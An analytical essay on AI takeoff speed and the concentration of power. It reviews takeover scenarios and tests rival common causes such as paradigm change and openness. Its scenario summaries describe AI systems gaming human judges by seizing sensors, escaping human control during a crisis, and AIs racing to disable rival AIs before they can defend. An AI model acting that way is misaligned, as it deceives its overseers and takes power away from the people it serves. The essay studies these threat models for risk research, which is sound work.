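# What drives both AI takeoff speed and the concentration of AI power: rivals to paradigm change

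## What are takeoff speed and polarity, and why do scenarios pair fast with concentrated?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI reason about takeoff largely through scenarios, or stories of how it might go, which differ mainly in takeoff speed and polarity. Takeoff speed is how quickly the transition happens. Polarity is how many actors or AI systems hold decisive power afterwards, with one in a unipolar outcome and several in a multipolar one.

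In most scenarios, a fast takeoff leaves power in one place and a slow takeoff leaves it spread out. This pairing isn't logically necessary, since many developers could advance quickly at the same time, or one could gradually outpace the rest over decades. A single variable may therefore set both speed and polarity. One candidate is paradigm change, in which a different and much more powerful kind of AI replaces today's scaled-up deep learning (large neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data). The rival candidates are the openness of AI research, the supply of hardware, the input that limits progress, the involvement of states, and rules on the use of computing power.

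### What counts as fast

People who expect a "slow" takeoff often mean different things by it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey, lists more than ten definitions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes, hours or days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic output instead. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even this slow takeoff would feel very fast to anyone living through it.

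AI progress can be fast without being discontinuous. It is discontinuous if an advance lands far above the trend of past progress. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. The comparison describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He predicted significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

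Some of the pairing comes from the vocabulary. "Foom", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's old name for a very fast takeoff, also means that a single AI overtakes the rest of the world, so the word describes both speed and polarity. The economist Robin Hanson rejected foom, and his view is called slow takeoff, yet he expects machine intelligence to double the economy within months. He denies that one project would leave all the others behind. Testing whether fast takeoffs and concentrated power go together requires a measure of speed that doesn't depend on who wins, and clock time is the best one. Clock time also matters for power, because a rival three months behind can catch up during a ten-year takeoff but may have no chance during a ten-week one.

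### What polarity counts

Polarity is commonly measured by counting AI systems, companies or states, and these counts can give different answers for the same world. Suppose three companies in one country share the lead and each runs a million copies of its best model. This outcome is unipolar by state but multipolar by company. By AI system, the answer depends on whether the copies act together. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch writes of "AI-enabled superpowers", which could mean any of the three.

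Specifying the unit, such as a company or a nation, can settle what looks like a dispute about facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had argued that even in a slow takeoff, one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he reports with some surprise that Christiano found this plausible for a major nation but had doubts about companies. Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. For example, a company already controlled by AIs it had built or bought could take over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps dirtier means. One AI, one company and one state would then be dominant together.

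### Seven takeover scenarios

Much of the literature consists of takeover scenarios, in which AI systems with goals that people would not endorse end up making the most important decisions about the future. The table sorts seven common scenarios by polarity, measured by the number of AI systems, and by speed, where "fast" means a jump in ability over a very short period.

| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
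|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Brain in a box | Flash economy |
| **Slow** | Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | What failure looks like, part 1; What failure looks like, part 2; Another (outer) alignment failure story; Production Web |

In the classic brain-in-a-box scenario, a single AI quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's, and nobody can stop it. The four scenarios in the opposite corner all begin with many AI systems slowly taking over the work of companies and governments, but they go wrong in different ways. Christiano wrote three of them. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the systems pursue crude targets, such as a fall in reported crime, and people gradually lose control of the future. In part 2, the systems develop goals unrelated to their training targets, seek influence to achieve them, and escape human control during a crisis such as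 a war. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the systems learn to make the world look good to their human judges and eventually seize the sensors the judges rely on. Critch's Production Web is a network of automated companies that maximise output until they have used up the water and air that people need.

Five of the seven scenarios fit the pairing, but that support is weaker than it sounds. Four of the five slow scenarios are multipolar, and three of those four have the same author. Of the two fast scenarios, one is concentrated and one is multipolar, so the fast half of the pairing rests mostly on brain in a box. A plain count understates that scenario's weight, though, because it has dominated the debate for so long.

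The flash economy is Critch's fast version of his Production Web. On day 1 a fictional company releases open-source software that can bargain in natural language, and developers use it to build automated trading organisations, with dozens operating by day 60. By day 90 many of them can predict the behaviour of human institutions, including the stock market, and many have their own AI research programmes. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They keep the public happy with free houses and food while they build well-defended factories. Early in the second year three of them start to cover the Earth's surface with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the others, but to avoid a conflict the three divide the planet and the space above it into conical sectors. Humanity dies out even though power remains divided. The story takes somewhat more than a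 year, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff.

Kokotajlo's scenario is a counterexample to the pairing because power becomes concentrated without a sudden jump in AI progress. Progress is much faster than today, many AI systems work across the economy, and every system has some reason to obey the authorities. Then one AI buys more computing hardware and devotes more time to improving itself. It does more research than its competitors, pulls further ahead, and finally defeats everyone else. The ending resembles the "brain in a box" scenario, except that AI has already transformed the world.

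Kokotajlo later found a flaw in his argument for this scenario. He had reasoned that a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough for world domination during and after the Industrial Revolution. If a slow takeoff resembles that revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, the necessary lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that size are common today. His review explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leading project has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If progress everywhere then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and catches up in less than four months.

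Kokotajlo pictures two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. If each relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows and the gap stays at three seconds, but if nine tenths of the push comes from a wind that blows on both, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Similarly, a leader can keep its lead through a slow takeoff only if it produces a large part of the world's progress itself. Kokotajlo thought that having 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research in one corporation would probably be enough. A slow takeoff can therefore still be unipolar, but research has to be concentrated before it begins.

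### Four views of takeoff

Scenarios show what people can imagine, not necessarily what they expect. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) compares the views of three well-known thinkers and an unnamed sceptic. It is part of Modeling Transformative AI Risk, a project that maps disagreements about AI danger as a network of linked hypotheses. The comparison focuses on the moment when machines can do almost all economically relevant information-processing work. The project defines an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research until progress becomes almost vertical. A jump is a sudden gain in ability around that moment which does not depend on such a loop.

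| View | Intelligence explosion | Jump around human level | Economic growth afterwards | AI power spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | No |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Yes |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months | Yes |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles over years or longer | Yes |

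Speed alone does not distinguish the view that power will be concentrated from the others. Christiano expects an intelligence explosion and Hanson expects an economy that doubles in weeks or months, but both expect power to be spread out. The jump column matches concentration exactly, since only Yudkowsky expects a jump and only he expects power in few hands. Four opinions are weak evidence, but they suggest that concentration is tied to a sudden jump more than to fast growth.

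The project's own reasoning also links fast takeoff to concentrated power. If ability jumps, one developer will presumably get there first, and for a while nobody else will have anything comparable. Speed itself affects concentration only indirectly in the project's model, because progress could accelerate evenly for everyone. Very fast progress gives laggards less time to copy the leader, and it makes a secret more valuable to a developer who can use it immediately. A comment on the model adds that AI development will probably speed up more than human society does. Leaks, imitation and regulation move at society's pace, so they would fall behind, though how far is highly uncertain.

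The project describes cases in which a jump would come from one last discovery, which acts like the missing gear in a machine that does little without it. Its example is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain. A copy that is 99 per cent complete would presumably have far less than 99 per cent of a brain's abilities.

### Paradigm change as the cause of both

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues to future AI, bases his account of takeoff on a missing gear of this kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence and that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, lack it. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated across some 100 million similar units. The instructions for the entire brain have to fit into a rather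 small genome, yet the same brain design, unmodified, took humans from life on the savannah to farming, science and rockets. He reasons that if evolution found such an algorithm, researchers can find it too. Byrnes calls the result brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) and guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes thinks that an AI with human-level ability and speed will need roughly one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a good home computer, both to run and to train from scratch. That is a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. He bases this figure on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, so it is a guess about an algorithm that nobody has written down yet. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips, which are still cheap and almost impossible for a government to track.

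Takeoff speed depends most on how much human research is still needed once the new kind of AI first does something impressive. Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years between that point and superintelligence, which a team of fifteen could complete in two years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, the same gap takes millions of person-years of research.

Byrnes gives several reasons for such a small number. Language models pick up human-level skills quickly because they imitate human text, whereas a brain-like system has to work everything out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did when it learned Go with no human games to copy. Most of the work is therefore in reaching human level, and going beyond it takes little more. A computer brain can go far beyond that level because it can be larger and faster than a human one and can copy itself. If researchers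 do get stuck, they can consult some 100,000 papers on the details of real brains. Finally, a slow takeoff would require a bottleneck that lets the new AI become impressive and then holds it back for years, and Byrnes cannot think of one.

From this he derives a takeoff of 0 to 2 years. At the lower end, a single training run carries the system from obscurity to superintelligence, perhaps within a week. His clock starts earlier than Bostrom's, at the point where the new AI still seems irrelevant, and so the passage from human level upwards would be shorter still. The AI does not have to improve itself for any of this to happen. Byrnes uses a formula of Bostrom's:

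rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Takeoff speed is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the AI, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the AI is to improve. *AI 2027* describes a fast takeoff driven by optimisation power, because AI researchers multiply the effort faster than the problems get harder. In Byrnes's scenario, takeoff is fast because recalcitrance is low, since the problems are easy after the paradigm change. Both takeoffs take months, which shows that a fast takeoff does not require a paradigm change.

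Concentration follows from the same few numbers. A small group can do the work, and it has little reason to release a product early. The first versions are unimpressive, the hardware is so cheap that the group does not need revenue, and engineers are more useful improving the model than selling it. Superintelligence would then appear in one place, in a world that has had no time to adapt. Byrnes uses the term "free energy" for all the unused opportunities that a sufficiently capable AI could turn into power, from badly secured chips to people who are easy to manipulate. Weaker AIs cannot use these up first, because many of them can be exploited only by a superintelligence. The first superintelligence could therefore crush or buy out every competitor if it chose to. Polarity here refers to how many AI systems hold power, and the group that built the first one may hold none. Byrnes also predicts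 that such an AI would have goals alien to humans, because it would learn from rewards without imitating people (*Foom & Doom 2*, 2025).

The account depends on its first premise, that language models will never reach general intelligence. Byrnes maintained this view in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), where RL means reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he had written that imitation is naturally limited to existing human knowledge. His example of what general intelligence requires is the ability to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

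Even readers who accept the new paradigm may doubt that it would arrive so abruptly. In a reply to Byrnes, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that a weaker, less efficient version will come before the complete one, and that developers will combine it with language models and run it on their largest computing clusters. He expects such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also argues that the AlphaZero comparison supports a slower takeoff. He estimates that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power, and programs for chess and Go took many years to pass through the human range. If Greenblatt is right, the takeoff will be longer, and the owners of the big clusters will be the first to have a useful version of the new paradigm.

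A July 2026 note in *Foom & Doom 1* keeps Byrnes's estimates of 0 to 30 person-years and 0 to 2 years, and cites *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). There, Byrnes disputes that language models show a new kind of AI needs years of small improvements before it works well. The case that they do rests on common estimates that their algorithms become three or four times as efficient every year. Byrnes finds that better learning algorithms have produced less than a tenfold gain in total since about 2018, apart from the Transformer, the network design that language models have used since then.

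Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches the performance of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at one six-hundredth of the training cost. He suggests that the 600-fold reduction might come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), software tuned to the hardware (2.5) and better training data (8). Brain-like AI would not depend on training data in the same way, and cheap training runs would let researchers find the remaining gains quickly. Byrnes calls the analogy weak evidence and says that he has no experience of training language models. The example partly answers Greenblatt, because it suggests that a long tail of improvements may be less typical of AI than it looks, but it doesn't address the years that Go and chess programs spent in the human range.

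Both the timing and the effects of a new paradigm are uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) uses the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. This gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as big as the language model within three years, and the same chance of one as big as deep learning within five.

Part of Byrnes's account is in tension with its unipolar ending. If a superintelligence takes only a few chips and a few person-years to build, only secrecy keeps others from building one. Byrnes acknowledges this when discussing regulation, saying that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors worldwide will probably be able to train such a system. These small requirements make the takeoff fast, but by themselves they would also spread power widely. The outcome is unipolar only if the first system secures its advantage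 before others learn the method.

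## What would show that one variable explains the pairing?

A drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall and often brings a storm, although the barometer has no effect on the weather. The drop is a common cause, meaning a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together. Paradigm change would be a common cause of the pairing if it both sped up takeoff and concentrated AI power. Openness, hardware and the other rivals could also be common causes.

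### Two tests for a common cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the idea a precise form in *The Direction of Time* (1956). One of his examples is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady are seldom ill but tend to fall ill on the same nights, because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through the example with numbers. Suppose the food is bad one night in ten, and each actor has an 80 per cent chance of illness on those nights and a 10 per cent chance on the others. Over 1,000 nights, each actor is ill on 170, and both are ill on 73. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on only about 29.

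The correlation disappears if we sort the nights by whether the food was bad. On the 100 nights with bad food, each actor is ill on 80 and both are ill on 64, as we would expect from two independent risks of 80 per cent. On the other 900 nights, each is ill on 90 and both are ill on 9, which again fits independent risks. A doctor who already knows that the food was bad learns nothing about the leading lady's health from hearing that the leading man is ill. In Reichenbach's terms, a common cause "screens off" its two effects from each other if they no longer vary together once the cause is held fixed.

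A variable can explain the pairing only if it affects both takeoff speed and the concentration of power. It passes the direction test if changing it in one direction makes takeoff faster and power more concentrated, or takeoff slower and power more spread out. A variable that speeds up takeoff while spreading power fails, because it would produce mixed scenarios, such as fast takeoff with dispersed power, and weaken the pairing.

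Screening off is the more demanding test. If paradigm change fully explains the pairing, power should be no more concentrated in faster takeoffs than in slower ones among futures with a new paradigm. The same should hold among futures without one. Any correlation that remains within these groups must have another source.

A candidate can fail this test and still be part of the explanation. An older entry on the principle, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two strangers who usually take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington. Both tend to wait for the next train if the first is full or has no dining car. Their choices remain correlated even if we look only at full trains, because the dining car still influences both men. The correlation disappears only when we sort by both crowding and dining car. Similarly, paradigm change might explain part of the pairing,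 with openness or hardware explaining another part. Crude categories can also leave some correlation, since "open" and "closed" research each cover many degrees of openness.

A variable can pass the test without being a common cause, because an intermediate step in a causal chain passes it too. Suppose that a fast takeoff lengthens the leader's lead, and that a long lead concentrates power. Among futures with equal leads, speed and concentration would then no longer vary together. But the lead only affects concentration, whereas a common cause has to affect speed and concentration separately.

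### Stories, beliefs and futures

The pairing could be a pattern in written scenarios, in a forecaster's beliefs, or in how the future could go, and each would need a different explanation.

Counting written scenarios is the easiest test and the least informative. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with high water also tend to have expensive bread, but nobody thinks the two share a cause. The encyclopedia explains that each year's value depends heavily on the year before, so the years are not independent observations. Scenarios aren't independent either, because their authors read and answer one another. Christiano alone wrote three of the four slow multipolar ones, so the pairing of speed and polarity in those scenarios may simply reflect his authorship.

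Some of the overlap needs no cause, because one description already implies the other. A dart that lands in a small circle, for example, also lands in any larger circle drawn around it. The double meaning of "foom" creates the same kind of overlap.

A forecaster believes in the pairing if, for example, they put the chance of a unipolar outcome at one in three overall but two in three if takeoff is fast. Beliefs can be linked this way without a causal connection between the things believed. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report of the project that compared Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson and a sceptic, describes software that can combine probability estimates for linked hypotheses. The arrows between hypotheses represent probabilistic influence, which need not be causal. One arrow runs from the arrival date of advanced AI to the number of breakthroughs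 still needed. An early date is evidence that few breakthroughs remain, but it isn't the reason few remain.

If forecasters who expect a fast takeoff also expect concentrated power, their temperament might explain the pairing as well as any feature of AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

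What matters for policy is whether a fast takeoff would make concentrated power more likely. That is a correlation across possible futures, and nobody can measure it directly because only one future will happen. The available evidence is about mechanisms, and written scenarios are useful mainly because they describe mechanisms explicitly.

### Speed as a cause of concentration

Speed itself might concentrate power, so there may be no common cause to find. In that case, faster takeoffs would still tend to concentrate power more even if we held every candidate common cause fixed, including the paradigm, openness and hardware. The correlation would disappear only if we also fixed the link through which speed acts, such as the gap in ability between the leader and its followers.

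The argument rests on simple arithmetic. Let the lead be the time by which the first developer is ahead of the next one. Then

gap in ability = rate of progress × lead

If AI ability rises by 2 points a month on some index and the leader is four months ahead, the gap is 8 points. Four months is roughly how far the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) trail the best closed ones. If progress becomes ten times as fast, what happens to the gap depends on the followers.

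| | Points per month | Lead | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 | 4 months | 8 points |
| Progress ten times as fast, followers still need four months | 20 | 4 months | 80 points |
| Progress and catching up both ten times as fast | 20 | 12 days | 8 points |

In general, the gap is multiplied by the speed-up in progress divided by the speed-up in catching up. If progress becomes ten times as fast and catching up three times as fast, the gap rises from 8 points to about 27. Faster progress therefore concentrates power only if the frontier speeds up more than followers' ability to copy it.

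### Could a one-year lead be decisive?

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) makes the best-known argument that faster progress makes short leads decisive. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more, even in a slow takeoff.

Kokotajlo's evidence came from military history. He borrowed the Elo scale for chess players, on which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 per cent of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had such an advantage over the world of about 1910. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Based on such cases, he treated a 30-year lead as enough for world domination. He says that he is not a historian. The comparison with 1910 also overstates the later army's advantage, because it would soon run out of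 fuel and spare parts that only the economy of 1939 could supply.

Kokotajlo argues that a leading project could extend its lead even if it can't innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In his toy model, every project can use all public innovations as well as its own secret ones. The project with the most secret innovations can therefore use the most overall, even if its rivals together discover far more. It also innovates slightly faster than any single rival, so its advantage in ideas grows.

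This works only if the project can keep its discoveries secret. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo expected an AI project to leak less than a whole economy does. He also expected leaks and successful spying to become only a little more common while innovation became 10 to 100 times as fast. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. A project with patient backers could also avoid selling its discoveries. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for example, had never made a profit at that time and was losing about a billion dollars a year.

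In this scenario, the leading AI companies go quiet, and several receive huge investments or come under state ownership. The leader starts one year ahead, which Kokotajlo considers normal for technology projects, but spying, sales and leaks may cut this to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, however, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would match the 30 years in his historical argument only if progress were at least 60 times as fast, and a one-year lead only if it were at least 30 times as fast.

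The main reply is that a uniform speed-up changes nothing. If research, imitation, espionage and politics all run 100 times as fast, a one-year lead is worth as much as a 100-year lead today, but it is also just as hard to get. Kokotajlo came to a similar view when he separated leads in ideas from leads in time. In a comment under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that the flaw had overturned his core argument and left something close to the opposite conclusion. He added that a lead could still lengthen because a famous leader attracts talent and investment, and a big company can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. But these forces would have to be very strong to offset how much leads shrink as everyone speeds up.

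Few people expect a uniform speed-up. Sarma and colleagues treat how fast AI gains ability and how fast it transforms society as separate points of dispute. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that leaks and spying may lag behind technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, and predicted that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth. He did not know whether the lag would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads.

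Another commenter asked whether the power to take over depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. The difference matters even in a uniform speed-up, which keeps the gap at 8 points but shortens the lead from four months to 12 days. The leader is as strong as before if power depends on points, but if the leader needs a month to turn its better AI into control over others, 12 days is too short.

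### What decides whether advanced AI is distributed

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project breaks the question of polarity into smaller ones. One hypothesis in its diagram, "HLMI is distributed", is true if many comparably powerful systems exist. HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, is AI that can do almost all human information work. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists seven influences on whether HLMI would be distributed by default. At this stage the project leaves aside any deliberate effort to gather most of the world's research in one place.

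| Influence | When it concentrates AI | Depends heavily on takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in ability | One project reaches the jump first | No |
| Fixed costs | High initial costs keep competitors out | No |
| Exchange between AIs | Systems cannot easily trade knowledge and code | No |
| Returns to hardware | Leaders turn profits into hardware and hardware into ability | No |
| Imitation | Copying is not much easier than discovering | Yes |
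| Secrecy | Developers keep major innovations to themselves | Yes |
| Fate of laggards | Leaders eliminate or absorb them | Yes |

Takeoff speed in this diagram means economic growth once the technology has matured. It affects distribution only indirectly, which fits the gap formula, where faster progress matters only if the followers don't keep up.

The difficulty of making AI slightly more intelligent once it is near human level is also a common cause in the diagram, though the project does not single it out as one. If improvement at that level is easy, an intelligence explosion is more likely and growth afterwards is faster. Extra hardware is also more likely to bring large gains, which lets rich leaders pull away, and the first human-level system is more likely to shoot far past that level. All these arrows point towards fast takeoff and concentrated power, so the variable passes the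 direction test. It closely resembles recalcitrance, which Byrnes expects a new paradigm to lower. But easy improvement does not require a new paradigm, and if today's methods turned out to allow it, they could produce the pairing too.

The diagram represents paradigm change mainly as the type of HLMI that developers build. The type affects fixed costs, the exchange of knowledge between AIs, the returns to hardware and the chance of a jump. It has no direct effect on whether an intelligence explosion eventually occurs, because the project assumes that if one type of AI cannot produce an explosion and another can, somebody will build the second type later. A new paradigm can therefore cause both fast takeoff and concentrated power most directly through a jump, which is fast in clock time and gives one project a temporary monopoly.

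A new paradigm would not necessarily cause a jump in AI capabilities. The project counts three major paradigms so far (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. If no more than two paradigms and nine breakthroughs remain, the last one may cover much of the remaining distance. If at least as many remain as have already occurred, the last is more likely to be a modest improvement on AI that is already almost as useful. However, if the last step is a "missing gear", a part the rest needs in order to work, it could cause a jump regardless of the number of steps. The project acknowledges that it has not settled how to define a fundamental breakthrough.

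### Lag, attack and defence

A draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reaches an even stronger conclusion about speed. They call the question of how many superintelligences will shape the future the polarity problem, and they model it as a race between two power-seeking AIs. The first tries to disable the second permanently, and the second tries to complete a defence in time. Four durations describe the race:

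- takeoff time, from an AI's creation until it is acting freely and is able to attack or defend
- lag time, from the start of the first AI's takeoff to the start of the second's
- attack time, which an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- defence time, which it needs after takeoff to prepare a defence

The first AI strikes after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes first:

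takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

attack < lag + defence

In this model, takeoff speed has no effect on polarity. With a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the first AI wins whether takeoff lasts a week or a decade. Shortening the attack time, defence time and lag by the same factor also leaves the result unchanged, as in the gap formula. Changing them by different factors can reverse it. In one of the draft's examples, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by one unit. If scarce resources make attack and defence take 50% longer while the lag stays the same, the defender is safe after 126 units, before the attack finishes at 150.

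Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to use the model without exact numbers. The first AI is sure to win if either the lag or the defence time exceeds the attack time. Someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days might put the probability that at least one of these conditions holds at 92 per cent, which would make that the minimum chance of a unipolar outcome. They give some reason to expect attack to be quicker than defence, at least at low levels of investment. In cybersecurity, for example, an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed.

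Takeoff time cancels out only because it is the same for both AIs in the model. If the leader's takeoff were faster than the laggard's, the difference would have the same effect as a longer lag. The shape of takeoff would also matter if an attack's chance of success depended on relative strength, as the draft acknowledges. Other changes to the model would favour a multipolar outcome. An AI that expects heavy losses from a failed attack may not attempt one, an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend, and an AI seeking sole power would have to defeat every additional rival. The basic model also excludes bargaining, although an agreement could leave several AIs in power.

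In the model, a variable that only shortens takeoff for everyone doesn't change polarity. To explain both takeoff speed and the concentration of power, a variable must also lengthen the lag between competitors or shift the balance between attack and defence. The draft mentions that unpredictable jumps in ability could lengthen the lag, because a long time may pass between the first AI to make a jump and the second. More AI projects would shorten the lag by filling in the gaps between competitors.

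### How economists compared rival causes

Economists have already tested rival explanations in this way for a different puzzle. Since the 1980s, American markets have become more concentrated, profits have taken a larger share of the economy, and fewer new firms have appeared. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates (2020) looked for a common cause of these and related trends. In their model, two firms compete in each of many sectors. Both invest in research, the more productive one leads, and the follower can catch up by inventing something or by learning from the leader.

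Akcigit and Ates set the model to match the American economy of the early 1980s. They then changed seven possible causes one at a time and compared the direction of each cause's effect on nine trends with the data. They counted an effect smaller than a fifth of the real change as no effect, so that a cause would not get credit for a slight effect in the right direction.

| Candidate cause | Trends matched, out of nine | Effect on market concentration |
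|---|---|---|
| Slower spread of knowledge between firms | 9 | Rises |
| Weaker bargaining power of workers | 5 | Little or none |
| Ideas becoming harder to find | 3 | Falls |
| Higher research subsidies | 2 | Little or none |
| Higher costs of entering a market | 2 | Little or none |
| Lower corporate taxes | 1 | Little or none |
| Falling interest rates | 1 | Little or none |

This is the direction test applied to nine effects instead of two, and it rules out some plausible candidates. For example, higher entry costs reduce the number of new firms but barely change concentration.

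In their second exercise, Akcigit and Ates measured how much each of four causes contributed. They let all four change together so that the model followed the economy's path after 1980, then returned each to its old level and checked how much of the change disappeared. The slower spread of knowledge accounted for 96 per cent of the rise in concentration, 84 per cent of the rise in markups (the margin of price over cost) and 51 per cent of the fall in new firms. Entry costs explained another 18 per cent of that fall, so one variable can explain most of a pattern without being the only cause.

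A common cause that explains the pairing may itself have causes. Akcigit and Ates take the spread of knowledge as given in their model, then look to patents for a reason why it slowed. The 1 per cent of firms with the most patents bought 30 per cent of the patents traded between firms in the 1980s and 55 per cent by 2010. They suggest that market leaders may have used these patents to protect themselves from imitation, though the figures alone can't establish this.

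There is no thirty-year record of AI takeoff to calibrate a model, so the direction test applies to it much more easily than the percentages do. The economic case also gives a reason to doubt that less copying would produce the pairing. When followers in the model can no longer learn from the leader, they lose hope of overtaking it and invest less in research. New firms stay away, and the leader, facing less of a threat, invests less too. Power becomes more concentrated while innovation slows, as in a slow unipolar scenario.

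## Does the openness of AI research explain it?

Openness is how freely developers share their methods, code and model weights. Sharing probably spreads power, because it would keep developers close together, while secrecy could let one race ahead. For openness to explain takeoff speed too, secrecy would have to speed up AI progress. That is much less clear, since developers who all keep secrets cannot build on one another's discoveries.

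### Faster progress, less concentrated power

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. Openness has several dimensions, and each comes in degrees. A laboratory could publish its ideas but keep its code private, or even let outsiders follow its meetings by webcam.

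He expects more openness to speed up AI progress slightly, because researchers would duplicate less work and more people could build on each discovery. Suppose ten laboratories each make 10 different discoveries a month. If they share everything, each can use 100 discoveries a month, and none has a lead. If they share nothing, each has only its own 10, and a laboratory that starts 30 discoveries ahead of a rival is three months ahead. Real laboratories are never this open or this closed, and many of their discoveries overlap, so the real effect on speed is smaller.

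The gain could disappear if openness made research less profitable. Companies invest in research partly because they hope to be the only ones selling the result for a while, so they might invest less if a law or custom forced them to share it. Bostrom gives several reasons why they would still invest. Copying an idea takes time, so its inventor has a head start even after publishing it. A company can give software away and charge for technical support. Talented researchers also prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputation. He concludes that a general rule in favour of openness could help or hinder progress, whereas one laboratory that chose to share more would probably help.

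These effects concern how soon advanced AI arrives, not how quickly takeoff happens once it begins. Openness affects takeoff speed mainly through competition. When every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the front. Bostrom imagines that making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished, or that the safe version runs a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead could accept the delay or the slower system. In a close race, a less careful rival would overtake it, so the leader can no longer choose to slow down.

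The same competition makes a single winner less likely. Bostrom distinguishes control by a small group from a singleton, which is a world order with one decision-making body at the top. A singleton could represent everybody. He expects openness to lower the chance of both. Openness therefore fails the direction test, because it makes takeoff faster while spreading power. Openness fits mixed scenarios such as Critch's flash economy, which begins when a company releases open-source software.

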